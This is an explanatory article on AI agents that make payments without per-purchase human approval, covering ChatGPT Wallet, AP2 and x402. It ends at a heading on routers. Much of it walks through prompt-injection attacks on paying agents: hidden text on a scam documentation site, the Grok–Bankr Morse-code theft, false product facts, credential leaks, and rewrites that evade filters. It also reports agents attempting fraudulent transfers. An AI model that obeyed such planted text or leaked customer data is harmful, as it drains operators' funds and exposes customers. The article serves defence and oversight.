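# AI agents that spend money without a person checking each payment: how they lose it and how to oversee them

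## How software pays without a person approving each purchase

A paying agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop, and some of those actions spend money. Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. The program around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as running a search, fetching a file or sending a payment. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent's permissions and whose money it spends.

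Most online shopping depends on per-payment approval, in which a person checks and confirms each payment before it goes through. Since 2025, AI companies, card networks and cryptocurrency companies have been building ways for agents to pay without that step, which is impractical when an agent makes many small payments. For example, an agent that buys data and API calls day and night (an API is a service that one program calls over the internet, and many charge per call) might make about 2,000 payments a day, averaging $0.10 each, from a wallet holding $5,000. It would spend $200 a day, making a payment about every 43 seconds, and the wallet would last 25 days. If a person took 15 seconds to approve each payment, approvals would take more than eight hours a day, seven days a week, and the agent still couldn't buy anything overnight while that person was away.

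### The agent loop

Agents of this kind run on one basic cycle. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, sets it out roughly as follows:

- The program sends the model its context: the operator's instructions, the task and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a search, a purchase or a transfer.
- The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, with the inputs filled in.
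- If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it. The model never moves money itself; ordinary code does that, on the strength of what the model wrote.
- The program adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its own agents. The data-buying agent might go through the cycle four times for a single purchase: to search for sellers, get a price, buy the data, and file it.

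The model keeps no memory from one call to the next. It appears to remember because the program resends a transcript each time. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes how the company's coding assistant sends the model the instructions, the user's message and all the earlier tool calls and results on every call. The transcript grows with every action, but a model can accept only a limited amount of text. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs strategies for managing its context for this reason. Programs typically summarise the older parts or drop them. If each purchase added 500 words, the data-buying agent would produce a million words of transcript a day, and the program would have to cut most of them. The model would then lose the evidence of what it had already bought, unless the program kept a separate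 record and supplied it when needed.

The model also receives the operator's instructions and a seller's replies as text in the same context. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model treats text from an outsider as an instruction or a trusted fact.

In ordinary use, the loop stops when the model returns a final answer, and a person reading that answer catches many of the mistakes. An agent with a standing task has no final answer, so nobody has an obvious time to check its work. Its errors also carry over, because a wrong result from one pass stays in the context for the next. At its normal rate, the data-buying agent makes about 670 payments while its operator sleeps for eight hours. They total only $67 if each payment is the usual size, but the loop itself doesn't limit the size or rate of payments.

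### A card purchase with approval

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, still has a person approve each purchase. It is a useful baseline because it separates hiding the card number from approving the purchase, two protections that are easy to confuse.

The user adds a card once, and an agent then finds a product and prepares the order. According to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026), the user next reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network issues a payment token only after the approval. This token is a stand-in for the card, with its own number, security code and expiry date. The business receives the token, and neither the business nor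 the agent sees the real card details.

The token limits what a thief could do with stolen details, but the system relies entirely on the person looking at the screen to judge whether a purchase is a good idea. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) confirms that every purchase requires a security check. However, the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The token would work just as well then, but no one would review each order.

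### An AP2 purchase with nobody present

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let a person approve an agent's purchases in advance. According to its documentation, payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 replaces that click with a mandate, a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. The signature is cryptographic, so only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

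AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both exist in an open form, which states conditions in advance, and a closed form, which fixes one particular purchase. (Other AP2 documentation uses the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate, for the user's advance conditions and for approval of a specific basket.)

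Suppose an operator wants a one-month licence to a weather dataset, for at most $40, from any of three named sellers. The purchase would run like this:

1. The operator reads these conditions on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model touches, and signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. The operator can now leave.
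2. The agent shops. The seller it settles on returns a checkout, with the items and the price, under the seller's own signature.
3. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. A hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document, ties both to that exact checkout.
4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the operator's means of payment. Its code compares the purchase with the conditions and, if they match, releases a payment credential.
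5. The agent passes the credential and the Checkout Mandates to the seller. The seller's code makes its own comparison and starts the charge, and the payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout.
6. The seller and the processor issue receipts for the two mandates.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code, never a model, to do all the checking. It also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it received a rejection for the previous attempt, so that one authorisation cannot pay for several different checkouts. However, the operator has approved only a class of purchases, so a $39 licence for the wrong continent passes every check if no condition specifies the continent.

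### An x402 exchange

The data-buying agent would more likely use x402, a protocol that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced in May 2025. It revives an old and almost unused web status code, 402, which stands for "Payment Required". The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a digital token whose issuer keeps its value at one dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, use the example of an agent that buys a weather report for one cent:

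1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the report.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a quote: the amount, the token, the receiving address and an expiry time.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that payment and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that verifies it against the quote.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network's fee and reports the result.
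6. The server returns the weather report.

The exchange takes seconds and needs no account, password or person. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, observes that the agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it with no review in between, which leaves no place for controls such as a confirmation step or a review queue. An operator who wants a rule must apply it before the signature in step 3, because the payment goes out after that.

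Steps 5 and 6 are hard to coordinate because a web request succeeds or fails within milliseconds, while a blockchain transfer becomes more certain only as further blocks of transactions are added after it. Until enough blocks have been added, the network can occasionally rearrange recent ones and drop the transfer. Some servers wait for confirmation, and others release the data as soon as the facilitator has verified the signature. Li and colleagues showed that faults in coordinating the two steps can leave a seller unpaid or a buyer charged for nothing.

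An operator can combine AP2, which records what the agent may do, with x402, which moves the money. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that uses both.

### Which payments can come back

Finality is the point after which a payment cannot be reversed without the recipient's cooperation. When a payment reaches that point depends on the payment rail, the system that moves the money, and a mandate does not change it.

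Card payments can be reversed, because the seller pulls the money through a card network that has procedures for returning it. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* describes a partnership in which Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks (reversals that a cardholder starts by disputing a charge) and refunds. ChatGPT Wallet likewise preserves the card's protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. Those protections may not cover a purchase where the agent ordered the wrong thing and the seller delivered it as ordered. Under AP2, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but the reversal still has to be made through the underlying payment rail.

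An x402 payment is, in practice, final once the blockchain confirms it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the facilitator relays the transfer to the seller and never returns funds. If the agent paid the wrong address, the operator can only ask the owner of that address to return the money, and may not be able to find the owner.

On-chain refunds are possible only where the seller has chosen a contract that allows them. Some sellers on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, use an escrow contract, which holds the buyer's money before passing it on. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 168,506 authorised payments through that contract in August 2026, of which 109 were voided before the seller collected the money and 70 were refunded. AP2's documentation lists real-time bank transfer systems such as India's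 UPI and Brazil's Pix as future additions, and describes them as "push" payments, which the payer sends instead of the seller collecting them. Each system has its own rules for recalling a transfer.

### The five checks at a checkout

When people pay for something, they check five things, mostly without noticing: whom they are paying, how much, for what, whether it is needed, and whether they have already paid for it. The three arrangements differ greatly in who or what makes each check.

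| Check | ChatGPT Wallet | AP2 with an open mandate | x402 on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paid | The user | Code, if the mandate limits the sellers | Nobody; the address comes from the quote |
| How much | The user, who sees the total | Code, if the mandate sets a limit | The facilitator compares the payment with the quote, but nobody judges the quote |
| For what | The user, who sees the items | Code, if the mandate describes the goods | Nobody |
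| Whether it is needed | The user | Nobody at the time of purchase | Nobody |
| Whether it is already paid for | The user, from memory | In part: the agent may not reuse an open mandate after a success | In part: one signature pays once, but a new signature is a new payment |

The last column describes the protocol alone. Operators can and should add their own rules. Without them, wherever the table has "nobody", only the model is left to make the check, using whatever is in its transcript.

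The common ways for these agents to lose money correspond to the rows. Injected text can change who is paid. A faulty or dishonest seller can change the price or deliver something other than what the agent ordered. An agent that misreads an instruction buys the wrong thing or things nobody needs. A lost record, or a program that retries after an error, leads to paying twice. It is fairly easy to write rules for amounts and payees, but much harder to write one for whether a purchase is needed, because that depends on what the operator is trying to achieve. A person at the checkout usually knows this without having to put it into words.

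### How far unattended payment is in use

By the end of 2026, software was making millions of payments a month without anyone approving them. The sums were small, and the number of payments that came from AI agents is far less certain.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, which counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base in total by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. The fee for a card payment that small can exceed the price of the service, which explains why these payments use stablecoins. The typical delay between funding a new wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days, which Chainalysis takes as a sign of continuing work rather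 than one-off experiments.

A payment count is cheap to inflate. A blockchain records that one address paid another but doesn't show who controls either. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the receipts went. About 85% of the payments moved between addresses that such traces link, and 21% were provably circular, including wallets that paid themselves. Some of the linked traffic could be a legitimate company's internal bookkeeping, so the researchers put genuine independent trade between $187,861, which demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million. They calculated that anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $355,583 in network fees.

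Hodge used buyers' behaviour to estimate how much of the spending came from agents. He started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5%, or very roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. His tests assume that an agent pays varying prices, and the stricter one also favours agents that use more than one seller. He notes that an agent that keeps buying one service at one price would look like a simple script.

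He estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in total, but the figure is uncertain. The data-buying agent in the running example spends $6,000 a month, so it would be a large part of the whole market, or the estimate misses many agents like it, or both.

Bitquery's count for August 2026 has the same problem on a larger scale. Bitquery found 18.3 million payments worth $2.6 billion across five blockchains, using the payment method that underlies x402, but 88% of the money went through a single contract for moving funds between blockchains. One wallet on Base had been making small payments to the same address about three times a second for 52 days, 13.2 million in all. Bitquery could not tell whether an AI was behind it. Without that wallet and a loop of one-cent payments on another blockchain, about 2.2 million agent-sized payments a month remained. Visa gives a different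 total, $15.0 million in adjusted volume over 109.6 million x402 transactions. The totals differ mainly because each analyst covers different blockchains and dates and excludes different payments, so none of them reliably measures how many agents are spending money.

Consumer purchases are further behind. ChatGPT Wallet, which began with US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan, requires approval for every purchase. An arrangement between Visa and OpenAI could eventually let coding agents buy APIs and computing power within limits the user sets, which is close to the running example but on a card network. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

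## Prompt injection: text that redirects an agent's money

A paying agent reads far more text from strangers than from its operator. The data-buying agent's instructions might fill a page, while its sellers send it quotes, listings, documentation and error messages all day. Any of that text could carry a prompt injection. Security researchers call an injection "indirect" when it arrives in a web page, listing, message or tool result. An unattended agent mostly faces this kind because nobody is typing to it.

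### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Most software can keep commands and data separate. A database, for example, can store a customer's name in a field where the name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model instead receives commands and data in one stream of text. The surrounding program inserts markers that label each part as the operator's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning or the result of a tool. Developers train the model to follow instructions under some labels and to treat tool results only as information, but nothing in the model enforces this learned behavior.

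Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the habit depends heavily on how the text sounds. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a text's label from a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages in each label in turn, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. Then they tested the probes on text whose style and label disagreed. In one model, text written like a user's request but labelled as a tool result registered as 87.6% user and only 9.3% tool result. In a conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when all the text carried the user's label.

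The confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% for the least confusing texts to 70% for the most confusing. These were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones resist better, but it still matters how they do so. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that recognises that a text came from a web page can ignore orders in it however an attacker phrases them, whereas one that only recognises familiar attacks may fail when the wording changes. They think that current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks.

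### From a hostile page to a payment

Attackers have already put prompt injections on the live web. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, catalogued 22 techniques for hiding or disguising instructions to AI systems. Some of the pages in the study were designed to trigger unauthorised payments, and one was designed to push the agent's user into a paid subscription. Another contained 24 injection attempts, apparently so that one would get past the filters. The study is good evidence that people are attempting these attacks, but it provides little information about how often they succeed.

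The security company Zscaler followed one attack all the way to the payment. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Mascellino (2026) covered under the same title on 6 July, describes a scam site posing as documentation for a Python software package. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker fills the site with keywords so that it ranks highly when someone searches for the package or for help with an error.
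2. An agent working on a programming task runs that search and fetches the page.
3. A person would see ordinary-looking documentation, along with an offer to sell a key. The agent's tool also returns text that the attacker has moved off the visible screen, and metadata meant for search engines.
4. The hidden text presents a $3 developer licence as the routine fix for an error, with a link for paying by card. The site also accepts about 0.0012 ETH, a cryptocurrency, at a fixed address.
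5. The model asks its payment tool to buy the licence, and ordinary code sends the money.
6. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displays a fake key, so the purchase appears to have worked.

The attacker doesn't need access to the wallet or the agent's software, because the text becomes part of the context at step 3 and the agent's own loop then makes the payment. For the data-buying agent, a $3 payment is 30 times the usual amount but only 0.06% of the wallet, so a limit on the total balance would not stop it.

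Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it against the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and the researchers set no spending limits in order to find the greatest possible exposure. They reported only a yes or no for each model, so it is unclear whether the other 22 would refuse every time.

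Nobody has confirmed that a real agent paid this scammer. The cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the licence fee, and Zscaler suspects the scammer had used it in earlier scams. The site also offered the fake key to human developers.

### Grok and Bankr, May 2026

In May 2026 an attacker used a social media post to take tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok could therefore spend money by posting.

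CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* between them give this order of events:

1. A Bankr membership token, reportedly a gift from the attacker, unlocked the wallet's ability to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that reportedly hid a payment instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the result as a public reply, in plain English, with Bankr's bot tagged.
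4. Bankr's bot took Grok's reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. The bot reported the transfer on 4 May.
5. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.
6. About 80% of the funds later came back.

Grok decoded a puzzle, as people often ask it to, and Bankr's bot did its normal job. The theft was possible because Bankr's bot treated Grok's output as a command, and nothing checked whether the account's owner wanted the payment. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this, but the developers lost that block when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one, and account owners can now turn off payments triggered by replies on X.

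BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the membership token to the wallet, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) repeats this, but CryptoSlate reports that the wallet already held it. CryptoSlate's reporters could not examine the original message because someone had deleted it, so the evidence that it used Morse code comes from other people's posts. All three sources give the same number of tokens, but BeInCrypto values them at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, while CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000.

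Accounts of the refund also differ. Some reports described the part the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding a bug. A group representing the token's community called the whole thing theft, and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after its members had obtained his personal details. If the group is right, the recovery depended on identifying the thief, which an operator can't count on being able to do.

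The data-buying agent could face a similar problem if a seller answered its questions through a chatbot. Even if the seller is honest, the chatbot's reply is outside text, because someone else may have influenced what the chatbot wrote.

### Attacks on AP2 purchases

AP2's signed mandates prove what an agent agreed to buy, but they don't show why it chose that purchase. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published a small first test of this gap in *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026). They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it a single task, finding outdoor basketball shoes. With clean listings, it ranked sensible products first. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the request.

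They also played a malicious customer trying to obtain another customer's data. The agent exposed the data in two of 10 trials and made a partial attempt to do so in three more. With so few trials, the true rate of exposure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Still, the experiment showed that an attacker could change the agent's decision without breaking any signature.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, which appeared in September. They used AP2's own sample software unchanged, assumed an honest user, and put all the hostile text in product descriptions. They tested small, cheap models from Google's Flash-Lite line, which the sample agents use by default.

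| Attack | What it changes | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | The agent fetches another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Altered cart | The signed cart contains an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| False fact | The agent recommends a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

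These results are for a persistent attacker, since the researchers reworded the credential and cart attacks over three rounds while keeping the model and scoring the same. The credential attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the cart attack's from 14% to 34% to 56%. Success also depends heavily on the model. The false fact worked only 23.3% of the time on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

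The tests used AP2's sample agent for purchases where a person confirms the cart, and that agent sets no conditions in its mandates. AP2's sample agent for unattended purchases limits payees and amounts, but Louck and colleagues have not yet run the false-fact attack live against it. Their rates therefore measure how easily text changes the model's decision, and an operator who sets conditions could lose less.

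The false-fact attack also works outside AP2. Louck and colleagues tried it on two unrelated systems for building agents. It moved the agent to the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other. Without the added sentence, neither agent switched in any of its 30 trials.

### Why a false fact is harder to refuse than a command

A seller has no authority over the buyer's agent, so a command in a product listing is out of place. A model can learn to notice commands in outside text and ignore them. But the agent has to read claims about products to do its job. If it ignored everything sellers wrote about stock, versions and specifications, it would order things that were unavailable or unsuitable.

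The false facts in the study were about whether a product was available or which product had replaced another. They did not contradict the user's request. The model reasoned correctly from a false premise and chose the more expensive item. Training it to ignore injected instructions does not help much, because these facts contain no instructions.

Louck and colleagues compared explicit instructions with false statements of fact. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus followed an instruction to promote a product in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios, while xAI's Grok models followed it in 52.2% and 58.9%. When the researchers reworded the instruction as a fact, it succeeded 71.8% of the time across 27 models from six organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) but acted on the false fact in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison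 shows which form worked more often but not exactly how much more.

Larger models were not reliably safer. The false fact worked on all 17 Google models in the main test, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on it 67.1% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on it 61.9% of the time once the researchers raised a length limit that had been cutting off its replies before it named a product. Before that, it had appeared to resist completely.

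Claude Opus 5 was the exception, at 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 6.5%. The researchers read its replies and found that it declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant, or suggested a third product. It treated the seller's statement as a claim to verify, which is probably the right habit for a buyer, although checking with the merchant offers little protection if the merchant wrote the lie.

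The study doesn't identify what in the model's training produced this behaviour. It also doesn't support choosing a model by its maker, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same company. In a separate credential test, Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku leaked data in 85% of trials and a Gemini model at the same price in 95%, while another Google model leaked in 5%. An operator would have to test the exact model it plans to use, and retest when that model changes.

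### How much better models have become

Models released in 2026 are considerably better at resisting injected commands. Anthropic reported that in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

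OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the GPT-5.6 generation, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported few failures when attackers typed to the model directly, but more when the attack came through tools and outside content. An agent that makes payments is constantly exposed to attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

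An attack's success rate also means little without the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attackers can make many attempts against an agent that runs continuously.

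Suppose the data-buying agent in the running example reads one page per purchase and one page in a thousand is hostile, a share that is only a guess. It would meet two hostile pages a day. If 73.3% of them worked, it would make about three bad purchases every two days. If 1.2% worked, it would make about one every six weeks. A better model reduces the number of losses but doesn't limit the size of each one.

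Even a very recent model can fail when a fake service looks normal. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) gave cryptocurrency wallets to agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku. Each model attempted 10 tasks, six of which contained an injection. Both ignored a forged invoice and a fake exchange. Opus 5.5 also declined to claim a fraudulent giveaway or hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku, by its own account, tried to do both until a safety filter stopped it.

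But both models proposed sending money to a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moves tokens between blockchains, because the documentation they had read presented it as genuine. Ghosh also asked Opus 5.5 to review scripted versions of such transactions, and it approved the fake-bridge deposit every time. A second model is not an independent check if it is given the same plausible but false information. The experiment was small and used only Claude models, and Ghosh truthfully told the agents that they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than usual.

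### Filtering and separating outside text

A filter examines outside text before the model reads it. Simple filters look for suspicious words, and others measure how similar the text is to known attacks or to ordinary content. Louck and colleagues built a filter of this kind, then had language models rewrite the attacks to evade it. Rewriting got 79% of the cart attacks and 17% of the credential attacks past the filter. The filter also wrongly flagged 12% of harmless texts in a deliberately varied test. At that rate, it would hold up 240 of the data-buying agent's legitimate purchases a day, if each involved one listing.

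Filters also have to cover text the agent fetches, because a paying agent gets nearly all its outside text that way. Louck and colleagues tested Google's consumer assistant with a false claim about a product. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when it fetched the claim from a web page. Three other wordings, also on fetched pages, worked in between 7 and 12 of 12 trials, and a page without any such claim never changed the recommendation. The samples are small, but the difference between pasted and fetched text is large.

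Another approach is to separate instructions from data more firmly. StruQ, for example, puts them in distinct sections and trains the model to follow only the instructions. CaMeL goes further by using one model to plan from the user's request and another, which cannot act, to read outside text. This split can stop a web page from adding a new payment to the plan, but Louck and colleagues note that it reduces the agent's performance by several percentage points.

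Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that plans purchases still lets false facts through, because the agent needs facts from that text. If the reading model's output wrongly lists a cheap product as unavailable, the planning model may follow its plan correctly and buy the expensive one.

Other designs check each action against the original task just before the agent takes it. Task Shield, which uses a language model for this, costs about $1 per thousand requests. Louck and colleagues consider such checks too slow or expensive for a payment company handling every customer's transactions. The data-buying agent's operator might disagree, since one check per purchase would cost $2 a day, or 1% of spending. But this check, too, could miss the purchase of a more expensive version of the right data, because that would still fit the task.

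Giving an agent trusted information protects it from false facts better than improving its instructions does. In a second Zscaler test, models had to judge a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. When the researchers supplied the official site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An operator can provide official addresses, expected prices and current product names in advance, so that the agent can check a seller's claims against them.

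### What an injected payment looks like in the ledger

A payment ledger records who paid whom, how much and when, but not the web page that persuaded the agent to pay. The Grok transfer appears on the public blockchain as an ordinary, correctly signed payment in block 45,543,997, as Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reported. An operator who knows what normal payments look like can still learn a good deal from the ledger. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that code can check a payment's recipient and amount against the agent's permissions, however the attacker persuaded the agent.

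*NOMOS* (2026), which tested rules for blocking an agent's actions, describes several injected payments. In one example, the attacker split a theft into three transfers of $10,000. In another, a transfer of $0 carried stolen data in its memo field, so a check on amounts alone would have missed it. Both were detectable because they went to an unknown recipient. A payment diverted to someone the account had paid before was harder to detect and could pass the rules.

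The table applies these patterns, and the attacks described earlier, to an operator's records.

| Attack | What the ledger shows | How noticeable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fake licence or fee | A small payment to a new payee | Noticeable if new payees are rare |
| Large theft, as with Grok | An unusually large payment to a new payee | Obvious, but often too late |
| Split theft | Several payments to the same new payee | Noticeable when added up by payee |
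| Data hidden in a payment | A tiny or zero payment with text in the memo | Easy to miss if the operator checks only amounts |
| Payment diverted to a known payee | A familiar payee, perhaps with an odd amount or time | Hard to notice |
| False fact about a product | A familiar payee and the seller's listed price | Nearly invisible in any single payment |

The last row is the most difficult case. Louck and colleagues compared 68 carts corrupted by the false-fact attack with the sellers' own listings. All 68 passed the check, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

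Suppose a seller supplies a quarter of the data-buying agent's purchases, about 500 a day at $0.10 each. The agent reads a false statement that the usual feed has been replaced, and switches those purchases to a feed costing $0.14. It then spends an extra $20 a day, or $600 over 30 days, on payments that all look normal. The operator might notice that the average price from that seller has risen by 40%, but couldn't tell from the ledger alone whether the cheaper feed was still available. To find out, they would need a saved copy of the page the agent read and another source to check it against.

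## Faulty and dishonest tools and sellers

An agent that makes payments can lose money even when nobody tries to give it new instructions. A tool may report the wrong balance, or a poor service's description may make it look like the right one. An intermediary may change a payment request on its way back from the model, or a seller may take the money and deliver nothing useful. In each case, the model can reason soundly and the transcript can look normal, so the operator has to check the tools and sellers directly.

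### Tools that report wrongly

The model cannot look inside the wallet, so it depends on what its tools report. A tool can easily get the units wrong. USDC software counts in millionths of a dollar, so an x402 quote lists a price of ten cents as 100000. If a tool mistakenly shows a $10 quote as $0.10, the model may approve what looks like an ordinary purchase, and the payment code will sign for $10.

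A balance can also be out of date. If a tool refreshed it once a day, it could be off by up to $200 at the data-buying agent's normal rate of spending. The error would be much larger if the agent had started overspending, which is when the operator most needs an accurate figure.

Some tools report success when nothing has happened. *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes 25 flaws that the security company V12 found in software for x402. One component, for payments on the Solana blockchain, treated permission to withdraw tokens as an actual transfer, and in V12's local test it confirmed a payment although no money had moved. A seller using it would hand over data for free. A similar fault in a buyer's tool could make the agent record purchases that never happened, and a false report of failure could make the agent pay twice.

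Ordinary code can catch many of these errors by reading the balance directly from the blockchain and comparing each payment amount with the original quote. These checks cost very little, but they do not help if they get their figures from the same faulty source as the tool.

### Descriptions that mislead

The program sends the model a description of each tool, usually written by the tool's developer, so that the model can choose between them. A seller's listing in a marketplace serves the same purpose. Whoever writes the description or listing can therefore influence what the agent chooses.

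In a small test, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) added one hostile tool to a catalogue and had a language model shortlist tools for 39 tasks. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to models.) When the tool's description ordered the model to select it for every task, the model shortlisted it all 39 times. Two softer wordings never got it shortlisted. A different selector, which scored the tools, shortlisted the hostile one in 69% of tasks without extra training and 62% with it, but that difference is too small to mean much with only 39 tasks.

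A filter could catch an order that blunt, but a seller can also get chosen by writing a description that looks relevant. Li and colleagues tested this in a May 2026 study of x402, using a copy of a public catalogue of paid services. They gave three models 15 queries in each of 12 categories, such as weather data and document generation. In each category they added one server with a name and description crafted to match what agents look for. MiniMax-M2.7 chose the added server 71.8% of the time, GPT-5.3 69.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.8%.

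After testing changes in wording, the researchers added fake sellers with separate web domains and realistic details. One fake seller per category drew 27.5% of selections, and five per category drew 60.2%. Fake sellers drew a smaller share in crowded categories. Five of them took 93.3% of selections in document generation, but 13% to 20%, depending on the model, in the more crowded cryptocurrency category.

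No money changed hands in these tests, and a chosen seller causes a loss only if it then overcharges or delivers something bad. Newer models may also choose more carefully. But Li and colleagues think the problem lies more in how agents discover sellers than in any one model, because three models gave similar results. They also found that a single domain accounted for 77.5% of the 13,760 listings in a real registry in April 2026. An agent could easily be wrong to treat many listings as a sign of a well-established seller or a competitive market.

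### Routers that change the model's requests

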